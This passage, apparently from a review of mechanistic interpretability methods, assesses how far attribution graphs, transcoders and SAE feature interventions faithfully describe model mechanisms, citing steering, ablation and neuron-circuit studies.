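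Larger cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) reconstruct the model's activity more accurately, but when that activity was changed, they predicted the direction of the effects slightly less accurately and were also worse at predicting their size. Better reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee a more accurate account of the mechanism. Per-layer transcoders predicted the direction about as well as CLTs. The largest per-layer transcoders had a smaller error one layer after the change, but their errors then grew slightly faster.

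These results can be consistent with the rank correlation of 0.72 between predicted and measured effects, because a ranking can be right when the sizes are wrong. Those ablations also covered only a few layers each. A graph is most reliable about what a feature does in the layers just after it becomes active, but many of the interesting claims concern chains that run through most of the model.

### Choosing the layer with the largest effect

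When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed a group of features, they typically tried many ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect, because a range that ends too early or too late misses part of the group's effect.

But choosing the largest effect makes confirmation easier. Suppose a group has no real role, and each range has a 10 per cent chance of producing a convincing drop in the answer's probability by disrupting something else. The test would wrongly succeed 10 per cent of the time with one range chosen in advance, but 65 per cent of the time with the best of ten independent ranges. Real ranges overlap, so their results are similar and the problem is smaller, but the largest effect will still tend to exaggerate the group's importance.

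This choice is less of a problem for claims about which groups of features respond. Selecting the range that most reduces "DAG" doesn't by itself explain why suppressing "Digital" affects features for the letter D but not those for A. A fairer test of the size of the effect would be to choose the range on some prompts and measure the effect on others, or to run the same search on random groups of features.

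### When strong changes do something else

Many experiments in this field use changes well outside a feature's normal range, such as −10 times its activation in the rhyme study. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied how a feature's effect varies as the change gets larger. They added multiples of SAE feature directions to the residual stream of small chat models and compared single features, sets of three features and random directions.

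One feature in Qwen3-1.7B seemed to represent the model's disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5 per cent of its responses to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. Steering the feature at a strength of +1000 removed the disclaimers entirely. At +500, the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead of giving the disclaimer, although only a minority of these responses were fully coherent. Steering a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B replaced the disclaimer with statements about what "we" do, and the text stayed coherent. A researcher's conclusion about what a feature does could therefore depend on the steering strength tested.

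They also found three features in Qwen that they could suppress one at a time without harming unrelated tasks, such as writing a recipe for tomato soup. Suppressing all three together produced sentences with placeholders in place of content, so each feature seemed replaceable as long as the others remained.

The joint change was also larger, so the damage might have come from its size alone. To check, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared it with random directions that distorted the residual stream by the same amount. Across the three models they tested, feature directions damaged unrelated tasks in ways that random ones did not. On Qwen, 7 of 72 responses contained placeholder text after joint suppression, against 6 of 2,400 with random directions. But the random directions also did damage, reducing the variety of words by about a third. Standard checks for repetition and length missed much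 of this kind of damage, and sometimes detected no breakdown even when the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal.

These experiments added a vector at every token position, whereas multiplying a feature's activation changes the model only where the feature is already active, so the damage in pathway experiments may be smaller. Even so, a random change of the same size is a useful control, and few pathway studies report one. The California swap needs this control less than most, because random damage would be very unlikely to make the model answer "Sacramento".

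### Whether single features are necessary

If B is a real step in the model's computation, removing it should usually make the model perform worse. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on features that respond to a single word and its variants. Removing such a feature has a clear expected effect, which is to lower the model's score for that word.

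Setting the features to zero in each layer of seven combinations of model and SAE significantly lowered the score of the matching word in 178 of the 208 layers. Removing a feature in an early layer mainly disrupted later layers, while removing one in a late layer changed the output directly. This is broad evidence that the features have causal effects, but most of the effects were small. For features that match ordinary nouns, the average drop was 0.063, and only 13 per cent changed the score by more than 0.1. For features that match numbers, the average drop was 0.522, and 58 per cent changed the score by more than 0.1.

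The result also depended on who had trained the SAEs. With LlamaScope, a public collection for Llama models, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank after 96 to 98 per cent of the removals. Features from two other SAE families were much harder to replace. Cho and colleagues report that such differences appear even on the same base model, and that the SAEs' activation function doesn't explain them. They suspect other training details.

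A feature that seems essential with one SAE could therefore seem dispensable with another, even though the language model hasn't changed. With the second SAE, the feature's role may be spread over several similar features, or other components may compensate for its loss. The study covers the simplest features. Cho and colleagues expect more abstract ones to be at least as unstable, but they haven't shown this. This instability is another reason to suppress groups of features instead of single ones.

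### A test on a known circuit

A more direct check is to compare a graph with a known mechanism, as Goodfire did for GPT-2 small. Goodfire used sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had shown in 2023 that certain MLP neurons promote later years and suppress earlier ones, and that the years they promote depend on the starting year.

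Goodfire's cross-layer transcoder (CLT) had about 590,000 features and predicted the same token as the model 59 per cent of the time. The graph for the 1711 prompt led back to the token "11", as it should. The most influential features also looked right, since in ordinary text they were active just before the larger numbers in a sequence, and one responded to a later date in Roman numerals.

The researchers then varied the starting year across prompts and measured which years each feature promoted. One of the strongest features suppressed years up to about 12 and promoted later ones, which is correct for 1711. But it had much the same effect for every starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another feature was active only for starting years from 6 to 14, and promoted years from about 10 to 30.

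The CLT found the right information and the right kind of feature, but it is unclear whether it found the right mechanism. The neurons in the known circuit adapt to the starting year, whereas the CLT seems to divide the task among features that are either fixed or limited to a narrow range. A large set of such features could produce the right behaviour for every year without working the way the neurons do. Part of the mismatch may come from how the features were selected, because Goodfire chose them from a single prompt, while the original study combined many prompts.

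### Circuits without a replacement model

Some of these doubts disappear if researchers trace the model's own neurons. The usual objection is that neuron circuits are too big, and Marks and colleagues found them far bigger than SAE circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this comparison was unfair to neurons. They repeated the subject–verb agreement task on Llama 3.1 8B with two changes.

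First, they measured each neuron's value inside the MLP, just after the nonlinear function. Earlier work had used the numbers in the MLP's output vector, which are mixtures of all the neurons. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, they replaced integrated gradients with RelP, a method that freezes the nonlinear parts of the model when calculating each neuron's contribution. RelP needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten.

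With both changes, neuron circuits were about as small as SAE circuits for the same accuracy. Around 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the behaviour when the rest were set to their average values, and removing those 200 eliminated nearly all of it. The researchers ran these tests on the original model, so there was no transcoder that could have worked differently from the model and no reconstruction error to add back.

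Arora and colleagues also found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from the city to its state in questions like the one about Dallas, and could change the answer by steering those neurons. Because the neurons are part of the model itself, bias from training a transcoder can't explain why this middle step appears.

A small circuit can still be hard to read, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. RelP also freezes attention while it assigns contributions, so it doesn't explain why the model attends where it does. Training models to be simple enough to read may not solve the problem. Gao and colleagues trained transformers with mostly zero weights and extracted small circuits from them. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates their main results but presents evidence that these circuits don't match the models' true computations.

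### Claims about groups and claims about features

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge many of their method's weaknesses but argue that its descriptions may still be "mechanistically accurate at a very coarse level". The interventions usually change a whole group of features and test only whether other groups and the answer become stronger or weaker. In principle, a graph also predicts the effect of any feature at any layer on any other, but these finer predictions have been less accurate when tested.

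A claim about a group can be right even if most claims about its members are wrong. Suppose a graph shows five Texas features each contributing 1.0 to "say Austin", and the true contributions are 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8. Four of the five predictions are wrong, but the total is 5.0, as predicted. If the true total were 2.5, the graph would still be right that the group supports the answer.

This defence works for errors that cancel out or affect only the size of an effect. It doesn't work for a skipped step, because if the transcoder has no features for an intermediate concept, grouping the other features won't reveal it. It also applies only when researchers can draw a coherent account from the graph, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of their prompts.
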